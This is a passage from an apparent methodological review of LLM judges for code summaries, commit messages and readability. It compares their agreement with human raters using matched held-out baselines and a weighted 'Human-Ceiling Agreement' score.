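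The references also differed in quality. Wang and colleagues found that many of the original summaries in their dataset were wrong, so they required at least 15 tokens and checked each summary by hand. This helped the overlap metrics. On Haque's data, Robinson and Kummerfeld found that all kinds of metric performed similarly with medium- or high-quality references, but only the LLM judges kept most of their accuracy with poor ones. ROUGE-L's result therefore applies to carefully checked references and may not hold for comments taken straight from a repository.

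More detailed instructions for the judge didn't reliably help. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same grading guidelines as the human raters, its alpha for adequacy fell from .58 to .52 in Java and from .63 to .55 in Python. Its alpha for conciseness in Python fell from .36 to .03. Asking the model to reason step by step raised some scores and lowered others.

An LLM judge may not separate the three qualities at all. Robinson and Kummerfeld asked Claude about accuracy, adequacy and conciseness in separate prompts. Whichever quality they asked about, its answers had a correlation of .59 or .60 with people's adequacy ratings and .35 to .38 with their conciseness ratings. When the question was about conciseness, its answers sometimes criticized the summary for being incorrect. Telling a judge to grade short summaries higher might therefore not be enough to fix the problem that Wang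 and colleagues found. Wording can still make a judge worse, though. When Robinson and Kummerfeld asked whether a summary was inaccurate instead of accurate, the correlation with adequacy fell from .59 to .16.

Self-preference, which the section on biases discusses for code, can't explain why the two studies disagree. GPT-4o wrote none of the summaries in Wang's study, and those in Roy's data are older than all of today's LLM judges. Self-preference could have affected the results of Crupi and colleagues, since GPT-4-turbo graded some of its own summaries. For Java, it overrated the adequacy of its own summaries by 0.13 points on average, compared with 0.13 to 0.63 for those by other writers. But people had given its summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5, so it had little room to overrate them.

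Robinson and Kummerfeld found that Claude gave the highest possible rating to 92.7% of summaries that Claude had written. They had no human ratings of those summaries, so the high ratings may have been deserved. They still recommend combining an LLM judge with an embedding metric, which wouldn't favor the judge's own writing. As another precaution, Petrachini, de França and Araújo (2026), in *Context Matters*, used Claude to judge summaries written by models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

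### How closely would another person agree?

An alpha of .58 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would achieve. Comparing it with the agreement among the raters is unfair to people, because each rater's grades are compared with those of other individuals, while the judge's grades are compared with a median, in which individual errors partly cancel out.

Suppose four people give a summary the grades 3, 4, 4 and 5. On average, two of these grades differ by 1 point. The distances between each person's grade and the median of the other three are 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. If many summaries had this pattern of grades, a judge whose grades were 0.7 points from the median on average would seem better than people by the first comparison and worse by the second.

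He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, call the second comparison a matched baseline. They hold out each rater in turn and calculate

$$\text{gap} = \alpha(\text{held-out rater},\ \text{median of the others}) - \alpha(\text{judge},\ \text{median of all raters})$$

A positive gap means that a person would agree more closely with the panel than the judge does. The method works best with at least four raters. With three, the held-out person is compared with the median of only two others, which cancels out little of the error.

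He and colleagues applied this to the summaries from Crupi and colleagues and to two other datasets. One has 400 commit messages, which are developers' descriptions of code changes. Six people graded how well each message explained what had changed and why. The other has 124 pieces of Java code that nine students graded for readability. The table compares the matched baseline with the best judge from each original study and with three newer models.

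| Task and quality | Held-out person | Best original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, adequacy | .84 | .58 | .59 | .49 | .52 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | .56 | .45 | .15 | .24 | −.01 |
| Java summaries, fluency | .52 | .22 | .26 | .21 | .29 |
| Python summaries, adequacy | .75 | .63 | .57 | .54 | .46 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | .54 | .32 | .38 | .44 | .21 |
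| Python summaries, fluency | .56 | .41 | .37 | .33 | .29 |
| Commit messages, what changed | .65 | .41 | .54 | .47 | .45 |
| Commit messages, why | .78 | .75 | .60 | .64 | .60 |
| Readability | .40 | .28 | .18 | .19 | .17 |

The original judges are GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. Each scores below the held-out person in every row, though the difference is small for the reasons behind a commit and not statistically significant for readability. Without the matched baseline, the judge would have appeared to outperform people in both of those cases, because the raters' agreement with one another was only .69 for commit reasons and .23 for readability.

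The newer models were not consistently better than the old ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was ahead of the original judge in four of the nine rows, and the other two models were ahead in two each. This is surprising because newer models have become much better at judging code. One possible reason is that He and colleagues reused prompts that the original studies had selected to suit the older models. Another is that people's ratings are partly a matter of taste, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily share a particular panel's taste.

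A judge could also lose points for flagging an error that the raters missed, just as a perfect judge of code loses points when tests miss a bug. The study can't show how often this happened, because the ratings are its only standard.

He and colleagues also tested two multi-agent methods, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, both with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. CodeVisionary did about as well as people on conciseness, with alphas of .53 for Java and .55 for Python, but its alphas for fluency were only .02 and .09. SE-Jury's alphas for conciseness were −.19 and −.24. On readability, both methods had higher alphas than the held-out person, but not significantly higher.

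### Why judges look best on disputed summaries

The three raters often disagreed, and all gave the same adequacy grade to only 51% of the Java summaries and 32% of the Python ones. When He and colleagues separated clear cases from disputed ones, GPT-4-turbo appeared to outperform people on the disputed ones. For summaries where all three raters gave different adequacy grades, its alpha was .45 in Java and .41 in Python, while the held-out person's was about 0.

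This comparison favours the judge because the raters' own grades decide which summaries count as disputed. For example, a summary might deserve a 3, and equally skilled raters might each give it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. If three raters give it a 2, a 3 and a 4, it counts as disputed. Their distances from the median of the other two grades are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, an average of 1. A fourth rater with the same skill would be only 0.5 points on average from the three raters' median of 3. The fourth rater looks twice as good only because the summary was selected for disagreement among the other three grades.

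An LLM judge is in the same position as the fourth person. To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. This person seemed to beat the other raters by .48 in Java and .39 in Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo led by .26 and .30. Its apparent advantage on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than people do.

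On disputed commit messages, GPT-4's lead in judging the reasons for a change was .24 over the raters' agreement with one another, but only .06 over the matched baseline. The commit messages had enough raters for a stricter check, in which one group of three selected the disputed messages and a separate group of three provided the comparison. The lead was then .03. Neither the .06 nor the .03 lead is clearly different from zero.

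### Giving clear cases more weight

Leaving out the disputed items would avoid this problem but discard much of the data. For commit messages, all six raters agreed on what had changed in only 34 of 400 cases. He and colleagues instead propose a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which keeps most of the items but gives more weight to those on which people agree:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - H_i)} \qquad\qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - H_i)$$

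For item i, H is the average distance between two people's grades, J is the average distance between the judge's grade and a person's, and R is the average distance for a scorer that picks grades at random, with the same frequencies as people. A score of 0 means that the judge does no better than the random scorer, and a score of 1 means that the judge's grades are as close to individual people's grades as those are to one another.

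Suppose people use all five grades equally often, and three raters give one summary 5, 5, 5 and another 3, 3, 3. Random grades would differ from the first set by 2 points on average and from the second by 1.2, so the summaries get weights of 2 and 1.2. A judge that gives both summaries a 4 is off by 1 point each time, which is 1 point closer than random grades on the first summary and 0.2 points closer on the second. Its score is (2 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.2)/(2 × 2 + 1.2 × 1.2) = 0.41. A third summary graded 1, 3 and 5 would have no effect, because its raters agree less with one another than with a random scorer.

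By this measure, GPT-4-turbo scores .57 for the adequacy of Java summaries and Claude Opus 4.8 scores .59. For conciseness in Java, Opus scores −.32, which means its grades were further from people's than random grades would have been. The readability scores are much higher, with Claude 3 Sonnet at 1.01 and CodeVisionary at 1.13, but they are weak evidence of the judges' quality because the nine students agreed with one another only slightly more than with random grades. As a result, even Mistral 7B, a small model, scored .61.
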